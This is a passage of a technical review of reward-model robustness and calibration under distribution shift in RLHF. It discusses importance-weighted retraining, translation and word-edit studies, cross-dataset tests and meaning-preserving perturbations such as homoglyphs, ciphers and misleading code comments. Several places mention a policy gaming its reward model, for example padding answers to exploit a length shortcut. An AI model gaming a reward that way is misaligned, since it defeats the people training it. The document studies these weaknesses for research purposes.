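W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of reward models can fit random labels on N pairs. For ordinary parametric models, R shrinks to zero as N grows, and so does the bound. So weighting removes the inconsistency, but according to the paper, this doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

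The factor W makes the bound weak under large shifts. If scores lie between −2 and 2, C is about 4.0. With 278,496 pairs and δ = 0.05, the second term is then 0.02 when W is 1, 0.37 when W is 18, and 2.1 when W is 100. The last value is three times the loss from giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Weights for text easily exceed 100. If the current policy makes each token in a pair of 50-token summaries 10% more probable than before, the weight is 1.1^100, or almost 14,000.

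The bound is only an upper limit, but the variance of the estimate does grow with the shift, because a few heavily weighted pairs dominate the average. This loss of precision is commonly measured by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the summary example, 1,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 62. For large datasets, the effective sample size is at most about N × e^(−2D), where N is the number of pairs and D is the KL divergence of the current policy from the initial one. For the 278,496 pairs, this limit is about 13 at a divergence of 5 and less than one at a divergence of 10.

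Practical methods therefore shrink the weights and accept some bias. One method raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. Another replaces the denominator with α times the initial policy's probability for the pair plus 1 − α times the current policy's, which caps the weight at 1/(1 − α).

Importance weighting may also do little for large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades over repeated passes if the network can classify all its training data correctly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account of this. Weights change which pairs a misspecified model fits at the expense of others, but a network that can fit every pair has much less need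 for such tradeoffs. A reward model that sees each pair only once may stop training before the effect of the weights fades.

### The experiments

Ackermann and colleagues first tested unmodified importance weights on a toy problem. The policy chooses a point on a plane, the true reward is a surface with many bumps, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too small to represent the surface. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on pairs of points the policy chose fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with these weights after every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy near the current policy. After three rounds, the policy was close to optimal.

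In the language-model experiments, a large public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, replaced human labellers. For each of 278,496 pairs of responses from the initial policy, this "gold" model labelled the response it scored higher as preferred. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and the gold model later judged the trained policies. The method alternates between training the policy for 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model on the reweighted original pairs. At each switch, it also makes the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty and resets the optimiser and the value function (PPO's estimate of a prompt's average score).

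The table gives the share of test prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The chat task uses AlpacaFarm, a dataset of short requests.

| Task and policy | Before RL | DPO | PPO | Method, 2 rounds | Method, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
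| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia-1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the method with three rounds. Every other row is a single run, and the 6.9B runs replace PPO with GRPO, a related algorithm. The gains are large on summaries but only about three points on chat.

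Two other baselines trailed the proposed method on Pythia-1B summaries. Weighted preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that weights pairs by the current policy's probabilities without dividing by the initial policy's, reached 47.0%. The other, which retrains the reward model on the policy's own responses with synthetic labels, reached 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, PPO scored 57.0% and the proposed method 70.4%. The extra reward model training lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

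These win rates measure the policy. They do not measure the accuracy of the retrained reward models on the policy's responses, or their calibration.

### How much the weights can explain

The method changes several things at once, and Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately, in single runs with Pythia-1B on summaries. PPO scored 59.6%. Resetting only the value function and the optimiser gave 60.0%. Keeping the original reward model but moving the KL reference to the latest policy gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The new KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained with three rounds.

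That remainder covers more than reweighting, because the full method also trains a fresh reward model in each round, and a fresh model may not share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. The ablations lack the needed control, a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights. Variation between runs is also large enough to matter, since PPO scored 59.6% in this comparison and 64.4% in another single-run comparison on the same task.

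The weights in the language model experiments, which used η = 0.001 and α = 0.9, were almost equal. The exponent η alone turns a log ratio of 100 into a weight of about 1.1. The mixture caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent applies, so no weight can exceed about 1.002. A pair that has become e^100 times less probable still gets a weight of about 0.9. The paper compares this exponent to averaging the probability ratio over the 106 tokens of a chat response, but that average would need an exponent of 1/106, nearly ten times larger. With such similar weights, retraining is close to an ordinary second fit on the same data, and the consistency proof does not apply to it.

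Stronger reweighting didn't clearly help. With two rounds and no mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. A log ratio of 100 produces a weight of 1.1 at an exponent of 0.001 and 20 at 0.03. If reweighting drove the gain, that change should have a visible effect, although the extra variance could cancel the benefit. In theory, retraining after every policy update should work best, but the runs that retrained less often did better. The researchers suggest that this is because the value function needs time to become accurate after each reset.

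The 2026 follow-up by Ackermann and colleagues strengthens the case for the KL reference. They left the reward model unchanged, used GRPO with a tuned penalty, and reset only the reference. Pythia-1B's win rate on summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. The earlier method reached 73.6%, but the two results are not directly comparable because the algorithm and tuning differed. Resets did not help Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

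In theory, resetting the reference several times has the same optimum as using a proportionally weaker penalty from the start. But neither a weaker penalty nor one that weakened on a schedule worked as well as the resets. The follow-up proposes that resets instead lead the policy to flatter regions of the reward, where small changes to the policy barely affect its score and the existing reward model is more accurate. Between resets, the reward model's loss on the current policy's pairs did fall once the score had levelled off.

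The inequality is mathematically sound, and the toy experiment demonstrates it under severe misspecification. The language model results are consistent with it but provide little evidence for it, because most of the gain appears without any change to the reward model, and the weights are too close to equal to explain much of the rest.

### A toy model of confidence

Covariate shift explains why a reward model can be wrong on new pairs but not how confident it will be. The following toy model is an illustration, not a finding. The reward model uses two cues. The content of the responses points to the better one in 70% of pairs. Length is a shortcut, and in the training data the longer response is better in 80% of pairs. If the two cues err independently, the best-fitting margin adds their log odds:

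margin = ±0.85 (content) ± 1.39 (length)

Each sign is positive if the cue favours the first response. When the cues agree, the margin has size 2.23 and the confidence is 90%. When they disagree, the model follows the length cue, with a margin of size 0.54 and a confidence of 63%. On pairs like the training data, the model is right 90% of the time when the cues agree and 63% when they disagree, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its overall accuracy is 80%.

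Then the policy learns to pad its answers, and the longer response is better only half the time. The reward model still scores the longer response higher in every pair, so its accuracy drops to 50%. The margins are as large as before because the differences in length are the same. Average confidence is 77%, so the model is overconfident by 27 points.

Text less like the training data could have the opposite effect. If the network no longer recognises either cue, it may respond to both at a tenth of their usual strength. The margins then shrink to 0.22 and 0.05, and confidence falls to between 51% and 56%. Accuracy is still 50%, so the calibration error is small.

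| Pairs | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 80% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Length no longer tracks quality | 50% | 77% | 0.27 |
| Both cues unrecognisable | 50% | 53% | 0.03 |
| Length uninformative, differences tripled | 50% | 98% | 0.48 |

In the last row, the differences in length are three times as large as in training, and the network extends its learned rule in a straight line, so its confidence rises with distance from the training data. Confidence on unfamiliar text can therefore be modest or extreme, depending on how the network's internal features respond to the text, which the toy model cannot predict.

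*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a measure of how clearly the reward model separates sampled responses tends to fall as the policy's distribution shifts. This is some evidence that margins shrink, but smaller margins might be correct if the later policy's responses are closer to one another in quality.

Ackermann and colleagues (2026) derive a more general lower bound on the loss added by large margins between similar responses. The bound assumes that similar responses have similar true scores, which makes a large margin between them necessarily overconfident. If true scores within such pairs differ by at most 0.5, the true preference probability lies between 38% and 62%, but a reward model that assigns them margins above 3 predicts a preference probability of at least 95%. If a tenth of the policy's pairs are of this kind, the excess loss is at least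 0.02. The assumption suits style and tone better than mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

### Why a change of prompt may do less harm

The same toy model suggests a reason why new prompts might hurt less than new responses. Suppose the score is the sum of a part u that depends only on the prompt x and a part v that depends on the prompt and the response:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = [u(x) + v(x, A)] − [u(x) + v(x, B)] = v(x, A) − v(x, B)

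The part of the score that depends only on the prompt, u, cancels when the two responses' scores are subtracted, so an unfamiliar topic that changes only u doesn't affect the margin. The effect of a new feature of the responses cancels only if it is equal for both scores, as it might be for an unusual layout that both responses use. If only one response has the feature, the margin shifts by the feature's full effect on that response's score.

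This would fit LeVine and colleagues' finding that their reward model was more sensitive to shifts in responses than in prompts, but their test does not isolate the cause. The cancellation also removes only the part of the score that does not depend on the response. If a new prompt asks for a one-line answer, a reward model that favours length will score the wrong response higher, because the prompt has changed which response is better and v does not reflect this change.

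## Controlled shifts applied to one reward model

Theory doesn't settle how confident a reward model will be on unfamiliar text, since its margins may stay as large as before or shrink towards zero. In a November 2023 study, revised in 2024, LeVine and colleagues at Scale AI changed prompts and responses separately and measured both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). A study by Clymer and colleagues from the same period changed prompts and responses together, so its results don't separate the two effects. The Scale AI study is an early baseline that covers one small reward model and one task.

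### Translated posts and summaries

The reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant. It is a version of DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with a few hundred million parameters. The test data were the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, which were also part of the reward model's training data.

LeVine and colleagues translated the posts and summaries into French, German and Spanish with OPUS-MT, a family of public translation models. They tested one language at a time and kept the labels from the English pairs.

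| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

Rows with translated text average the three languages. The last column is not a result from the study but a calculation from accuracy and ECE. The overall gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, and equals it if every bin errs in the same direction. If the model is overconfident in every bin, then

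average confidence = accuracy + ECE

For the English pairs, this gives 72.3% + 14.5% = 86.8%. The true average confidence is lower if some bins are underconfident. For example, if a tenth of the pairs fall in a bin that is underconfident by 5 points, the formula overstates average confidence by 1 point.

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points but its confidence by only about 1 point, which is within the error of the formula. The model got 34% of these pairs wrong, while its confidence implied an error rate of 14%. Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and confidence by about 6 points. The ECE improved in this case because confidence had been too high to begin with and fell by more than accuracy did.

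The three languages gave similar results. Accuracy on translated summaries was 65.2% in German, 65.5% in French and 66.4% in Spanish, and the ECE ranged from 19.2% to 20.5%. With translated posts, accuracy stayed between 70.2% and 70.4% and the ECE between 10.6% and 11.1%. A quirk of one language is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But all three tests used the same pairs and the same family of translation models, so they are not independent.

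Translating the post as well as the summaries lowered accuracy by a further 1.3 points. If the mismatch between the English post and the translated summaries had been the main problem, translating the post should have restored most of the lost accuracy.

Later papers sometimes misreport these numbers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the 65.7% figure to replacing words with random ones, but that figure comes from the translated summaries.

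### Random edits to the words

The shift caused by translation can't be increased gradually, so LeVine and colleagues also edited the text at random. Each word had a set probability of being edited, and an edit could be an insertion, a deletion or a replacement with a random word from the same language. A higher probability means a larger shift. They ran ten trials with different random edits and plotted the averages.

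One of the paper's examples is a sentence asking whether a relationship can be fixed. At an edit probability of 25%, "fixed" becomes "trombidiid" and the words "juryman vasty" appear before "relationship", but a reader can still guess the meaning. At 75%, little of the grammar remains and the sentence contains words such as "waxflower" and "keratitis".

When the researchers edited the summaries lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. With heavier edits, confidence fell quickly and caught up with accuracy, and calibration was better than on the original English summaries. Edits to the posts had a much weaker effect. Accuracy declined, but the ECE barely changed, and even posts made entirely of random words lowered accuracy and confidence less than the researchers had expected.

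The translation results resemble those for an edit probability of about 15%, and a simple detector of unfamiliar inputs also placed the translations near that level. A deployed reward model might well receive fluent French, which fell in the range where this model was most overconfident.

Good calibration on heavily edited summaries has little practical value once accuracy is near chance. Random edits change the length of both summaries in about the same proportion, so the longer summary usually stays longer. If length alone had produced the large margins, as in the shortcut model of the previous section, confidence should have stayed high after the editing. It fell, so the margins must have depended at least partly on recognisable wording.

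### Comparison with classifiers

LeVine and colleagues had reason to expect worse calibration under every shift. They cite *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), which found that classifiers' accuracy falls and their ECE rises when test data differ from training data. The translated and lightly edited summaries fit this pattern, but the heavily edited summaries and the altered posts do not.

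Part of the difference may come from how a reward model computes its confidence. A classifier scores several classes for one input, whereas a reward model scores two texts with the same network and subtracts one score from the other. As random words replace more of the original ones, the two summaries become more alike because both are increasingly samples of random words, so the network may give them closer scores. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it.

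Corruption also affects image labels and preference labels differently. A noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a classifier that no longer recognises it is wrong. But when two summaries are made of random words, neither may be better, and a confidence of 50% is then correct. The agreement between confidence and accuracy is therefore due as much to the destruction of the text as to any property of the reward model.

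### An overconfident starting point

The finding that translating posts improved calibration depends on the model's poor calibration in English. Suppose a developer had first used temperature scaling, dividing the reward differences by a constant so that average confidence on the English pairs equalled accuracy. If, for simplicity, every pair has the average confidence, that constant is about 2.0. The developer could then divide the reward differences for the translated pairs by the same constant.

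| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Confidence after rescaling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 72.3% | 0 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 67.7% | −2.6 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 71.3% | +5.6 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 70.1% | +5.7 points |

With this starting point, translating the posts makes the model underconfident, which slightly worsens its calibration, while translating the summaries still makes it overconfident. The figures are rough because real pairs differ in their margins, but the direction of the two effects is informative. The study's finding for summaries would probably hold for a well-calibrated model of the same kind, but the improvement it found for posts probably would not.

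Other reward models can be much better calibrated before any shift. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8% for a reward model trained on users' conversations with chat models. Its researchers fitted a logistic curve from margins to confidence on half of a set of benchmark pairs and measured the ECE on the other half. Both halves came from the same distribution, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated the model would be under shift.

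Hong and colleagues propose a reason why reward models become overconfident in the first place. The last layer of a reward model multiplies the network's internal representation of a response, its hidden state, by a vector of weights. The margin of a pair is therefore

margin = (length of the weight vector) × (length of the difference between the two hidden states) × (cosine of the angle between them)

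In their experiments, the weight vector kept a length of about one, its expected value at the start of training. The difference between hidden states grew during training and varied more from pair to pair, with a long tail of large values. For correctly ranked pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss falls as this difference grows. The researchers compare this to earlier findings that classifiers become overconfident as their raw outputs grow. But they define overoptimisation in terms of accuracy, so their account of overconfidence rests on that analogy and on the size of the hidden states.

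### Whether the original labels still apply

In all these tests, LeVine and colleagues compared the reward model's judgements with labels for the original English text. They concede that the labels may no longer hold for heavily edited text. Light edits cause a milder version of the same problem, because random edits can damage the better summary more than the worse one. A reward model that correctly prefers the less damaged summary is then marked wrong.

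Translation errors could have a similar effect. To see how large it would have to be, let f be the share of pairs in which translation reverses the true preference. Suppose the reward model is still right on 72.3% of pairs by their new, true order, and that its errors are unrelated to the reversals. Its agreement with the old labels is then

0.723 × (1 − f) + 0.277 × f

This equals 65.7% when f is about 0.15, so translation would have to reverse the preference in roughly one pair in seven to account for the whole loss. That is a high rate for short summaries in French, German and Spanish. But labellers often disagree about summaries, and when two summaries are close in quality, one clumsily translated phrase could reverse the preference.

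Translating text out of English and back helps to separate the damage done by translation from the effect of changing the language. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways designed not to change which response was better. They tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and measured accuracy but not calibration. For one alteration, they translated prompts and responses from English to Spanish and back five times, also with OPUS-MT. Accuracy fell by 15 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13 points for models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, but by only 5 points for an 8-billion-parameter model.

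These models were given only English text, so an unfamiliar language can't explain their losses. Ten translations in a row do more damage than one, and Wu and colleagues altered prompts as well as responses, so their results don't apply directly to the Scale study. But they make it likely that awkward or wrong translations caused some of that study's 6.6-point loss. A bilingual labeller could have settled this by judging a sample of the translated pairs.

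Some alterations almost entirely avoid the label problem. Wu and colleagues also replaced letters with characters that look the same but have a different computer code, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "e". A person would not notice the change and would prefer the same response as before, so the labels are still correct, but the network receives text that is far from its training data. The accuracy of two 70-billion-parameter models fell from 92% and 91% to 59%, and that of a 20-billion-parameter model fell from 88% to 53%. Accuracy on far-shifted text can therefore approach chance because the reward model fails, not only because the text has lost its meaning. It is unknown whether confidence also fell.

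### Why changing the post did little harm

LeVine and colleagues conclude that reward models are more sensitive to shifts in responses than in prompts. One reason could be the cancellation described in the previous section, since both responses share the same prompt. But a summary should match its post. Without the post, a reader can judge whether a summary is fluent and coherent, but not whether it is accurate or leaves out the main point. If a reward model does nearly as well with a post made of random words, it was probably judging most pairs from the summaries alone.

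On this reading, the small loss is a sign of weakness, because a reward model that ignores the post is insensitive to changes in it and will also overrate a fluent summary that gets the facts wrong. A direct test would pair each set of summaries with a different post. A model that uses the post should then lose most of its confidence.

The researchers explain the translation results differently. They suggest that pretraining on many languages lets the network represent foreign text much like English text, so translations are fairly close to its training data. This may be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain the difference between posts and summaries. If the network represented French much like English, translating the summaries should also have had little effect, yet it reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the posts.

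Results on larger models contradict the idea that changes to prompts are generally harmless. Wu and colleagues left the responses in plain English and encoded only the prompt, using either Rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, or Rot-2, which shifts each letter by two places. They put a short explanation of the cipher, with an example, before the encoded text. Rot-13 is common on the internet and Rot-2 is rare, so a model that had learned to decode such text should do better on Rot-13.

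| Reward model | Plain prompt | Rot-13 prompt | Rot-2 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 92% | 66% | 66% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 28% | 19% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 66% | 60% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% | 65% | 64% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% | 66% | 63% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 92% | 68% | 65% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 79% | 60% | 59% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 77% | 77% |
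| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 95% | 86% | 80% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 92% | 78% | 67% |

The first seven models give each response a score. The last three are generative, meaning they read both responses together and state which is better. Six of the seven scoring models fell to between 59% and 68% accuracy, with only small differences between the two ciphers, which suggests that they decoded little. They apparently reached that accuracy from the responses alone.

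This helps to reconcile the two studies. RewardBench contains many pairs in which the prompt determines which response is better, and most of the larger models score far higher when given the prompt. The DeBERTa model scored 72.3% on summaries before the shift. If it made little use of the posts, changing them would have had little effect on its score. A small drop under prompt shift can therefore reflect the task and how the model uses the prompt more than any general robustness of reward models.

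The results for GRM-Llama3-8B also contradict the finding that changes to prompts don't affect calibration, even though Wu and colleagues did not measure calibration. Average confidence can't fall below 50%, so an accuracy of 19% means the ECE is at least 31 percentage points, whatever the margins are, and an accuracy of 28% means it is at least 22 points.

The same argument applies to responses. In one test, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct Python program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one. The comments don't change what the programs do, but accuracy fell below 50% for eight of the ten models, and from 96% to 10% for GRM-Llama3.2-3B. Because a model's confidence in the response it prefers is at least 50%, GRM-Llama3.2-3B's ECE on these pairs must be at least 40 points. Random words remove the cues a reward model relies on, so its margins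 can shrink, whereas these comments add a strong misleading cue. Reward models are therefore not always well calibrated far from their training data. A policy in training is also more likely to find misleading cues than to write random words.

### One small model and one task

LeVine and colleagues say their word edits don't represent any real-world shift, and they leave other models and other kinds of shift to future work. The results may well differ in those cases. The DeBERTa model is small by current standards, and *RewardUQ*, which compared several kinds of reward model on accuracy and calibration, found that size and the choice of starting model mattered most for performance.

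Larger models aren't always more robust, though. Wu and colleagues simulated typing errors by replacing one letter in 30% of words with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scoring model lost 17 points of accuracy, while the company's 8-billion-parameter scoring model lost 4 and its 70-billion-parameter generative model lost 2. The type of model may also matter. In *GRAM* (2025), a scoring model was more accurate than a generative one on familiar test data but less accurate on unfamiliar data.

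Hong and colleagues also tested new prompts and new responses separately, with a better design. They trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 language models. One test set combined new prompts with responses from those 17 models. Another kept the training prompts but took responses from four other models. A third changed both, and a fourth changed neither. The public reward model ArmoRM supplied the preference labels in place of human judges. Because it can score any new response, the labels are made for the exact text being tested, which removes the main weakness of the translations and word edits. The shift is also closer to what RLHF produces, since all the responses are fluent answers from chat models. But the comparison measures only accuracy, and it treats ArmoRM's errors as correct labels.

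*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tests calibration in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, that estimates whether a partly written solution to a math problem will succeed. The paper reports ECE and Brier scores on familiar problems and on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. These scores measure calibration on single solutions, so they can't confirm or refute what the Scale study found for pairs of summaries.

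## Tests across datasets and on public benchmarks

Researchers can study more realistic shifts by training a reward model on one preference dataset and testing it on others. They then know what data the model was trained on, but the datasets usually differ in several ways at once. Researchers can also use public benchmarks to test many released models, but these usually don't show how far the test pairs are from each model's training data. Most of these tests measure only accuracy.

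### Training on one dataset and testing on five others

Lin and colleagues used six preference datasets. People labelled four of them: Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, conversations from Chatbot Arena (a website where users compare two models' answers), WebGPT's answers to questions from a Reddit forum, and the summary comparisons. GPT-4 labelled the other two, UltraFeedback and Nectar. The researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Arena or UltraFeedback, then tested each on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on the other five datasets.

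They compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind. An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The score of a response A to a prompt x is

r(x, A) = β × log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)]

where π is the policy after DPO and π₀ is the policy before it. A response therefore scores highly if training has made it more probable. Lin and colleagues set β to 0.03, so a response that has become e^100 times more probable scores 3.

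The table gives accuracy in distribution and the average over the five other datasets, each a mean of three training runs.

| Starting model | Training set | Explicit: in → out | Fall | Implicit: in → out | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3% → 62.2% | 13.1 | 74.6% → 59.2% | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% → 64.1% | 6.7 | 70.8% → 59.7% | 11.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5% → 65.6% | 11.9 | 74.8% → 62.0% | 12.8 |
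| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1% → 65.3% | 13.8 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7% → 68.3% | 3.4 | 75.3% → 66.3% | 9.0 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5% → 69.0% | 13.5 | 79.9% → 67.7% | 12.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8% → 64.6% | 14.2 | 81.1% → 62.6% | 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3% → 68.1% | 4.2 | 70.7% → 63.2% | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6% → 69.2% | 12.4 | 81.7% → 66.4% | 15.3 |

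Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy fell by 10.4 points for the explicit models and 13.2 for the implicit models. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of in-distribution comparisons, which matches 14 of the 27 training runs, and in over 90% of out-of-distribution comparisons. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit model was less accurate than the explicit one on unfamiliar data by 3 points on average and 7 at most, far less than either kind of model loses when the dataset changes.

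The advantage is also less uniform than one would expect from the 90% figure. On individual datasets, the explicit version of Gemma-2B did better in 11 of 15 out-of-distribution comparisons. The implicit version did slightly better in the other four, when trained on Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar, and when trained on HH-RLHF and tested on WebGPT or the summaries.

The researchers mention a conjecture that learning to write preferred responses is harder than learning to recognise them. A difference in training could also contribute. The implicit models were trained for two passes over the data and the explicit models for one, because those settings gave the highest validation accuracy on UltraFeedback. The extra pass might improve the fit to familiar pairs but worsen it for unfamiliar ones, and the study does not compare the two kinds of model after the same number of passes.

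The explicit model was again more accurate than the implicit one in separate tests of prompt shift and response shift, both with Gemma-2B. After two rounds of iterative DPO, a Gemma-2B policy trained with the explicit model's labels beat GPT-4's responses 13.9% of the time on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 11.1% for a policy trained with the implicit model's labels.

### Separating the loss from the difficulty of the test set

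A model's average accuracy over the five other datasets depends on both how well it generalises and how hard those datasets are to judge. The HH-RLHF models lost only 3 to 7 points, but this is weak evidence that they generalise best, because their accuracy was low to begin with and their tests exclude HH-RLHF itself, the hardest dataset for the other models.

A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set. The labels, and the disagreement among labellers that limits accuracy, then stay the same. These are the results for the explicit version of Gemma-2B:

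| Training set | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Arena | Nectar | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 68.9% | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% | 67.8% | 59.1% | 58.7% |

On HH-RLHF pairs, the model trained on HH-RLHF is 12 points more accurate than the one trained on UltraFeedback and 16 points more accurate than the one trained on Arena. On Arena pairs, the model trained on UltraFeedback is as accurate as the one trained on Arena. Changing the training dataset can therefore lower accuracy by 0 to 16 points, even with the same starting model and training method.

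The amount of training data may explain the lack of any loss on Arena. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 samples from UltraFeedback, while the whole Arena dataset has 22,000. The larger number of training pairs could have made up for their lower similarity to the test pairs.

None of the three models was trained on Nectar, WebGPT or the summaries, so their accuracy on these datasets can be compared directly. It averages 64.8% after training on UltraFeedback, 61.9% after Arena and 61.2% after HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF model has the lowest average, so its small drop in accuracy doesn't reflect better generalisation, at least for Gemma-2B.

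The test datasets also differ in how unfamiliar they are to each model. Nectar draws its prompts from several sources, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The models trained on HH-RLHF and Arena get their best out-of-distribution results on Nectar, and the model trained on UltraFeedback gets its second best there. Shared prompts may partly explain these results.

### Disagreement about what counts as better

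Some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from different labelling rules. HH-RLHF includes comparisons in which the less harmful answer should win, so a refusal can be the better response. Arena users chose whichever answer they liked. The model trained on Arena gets 54.2% on HH-RLHF, close to chance, although people labelled both datasets.

Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench, where the safety category checks whether a reward model prefers refusals when they are appropriate. The explicit model's accuracy in each category was as follows:

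| Training set | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 89.6% | 35.9% | 37.7% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 89.3% | 40.4% | 74.1% | 70.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.8% | 46.6% | 52.4% | 83.0% |

The Arena model's safety accuracy of 37.7% is well below chance, which suggests that it systematically favored the wrong response rather than being unable to distinguish the two. It had probably learned to score answers above refusals. The model trained on HH-RLHF, where the preferences are closer to the benchmark's, was 36 points more accurate.

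Lin and colleagues did not report calibration, but the Arena model's accuracy is so far below 50% that its ECE must be at least 12 points on safety and 14 on hard chat. Accuracy above 50% does not imply a minimum ECE, so calibration on the five other datasets is unknown.

In 2023, Clymer and colleagues tested a wider range of distribution shifts, 69 in eight categories. They found that reward models favoured personas that resemble internet text and did not learn by default to judge whether a response follows its instructions. This finding also concerns which response a model prefers, and it points to the same problem as the safety results. The training pairs can fit several rules equally well, and only unfamiliar pairs show which one the model has learned.

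### Rewriting pairs without changing their meaning

Another way to keep the rule fixed is to rewrite the test pairs. Wu and colleagues did this with RewardBench, so each altered pair can be compared with an original that has the same label. Besides the translations, ciphers, typing errors and code comments, their transformations include added quotation marks, made-up web addresses, simulated speech-recognition errors and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

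All ten released models lost accuracy, and their ranking changed. Among the seven that score one response at a time, the most accurate model on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who picks the top model on RewardBench may therefore not get the most accurate one for slightly different text.

One transformation exposed a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. In every pair, the preferred solution puts its final answer in a box, while the rejected one puts it under the heading "Answer", so a reward model could rank every pair correctly from the format alone. When the researchers swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the preferred solutions' scores fell, the rejected ones' rose, and accuracy dropped from above 95% to as low as 73%. If the swap affected only the pairs that format alone had decided, those pairs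 made up about 22% of the total.

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations rated on five scales, so the training data is known. The ordinary model learned to predict these ratings. Training also penalized a second model whenever it scored a response and its paraphrase differently. Each fall in the table is an average over all the transformations that apply to that category.

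| Category | Ordinary: original → rewritten | Fall | With paraphrase penalty: original → rewritten | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% → 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% → 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% → 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% → 69.1% | 15.8 |

The ordinary model's performance fell most on reasoning, which consists of code and mathematics. Its training set, HelpSteer2, has no data specifically on either, but this category also has some of the most misleading transformations, so distance from the training data may not be the cause.

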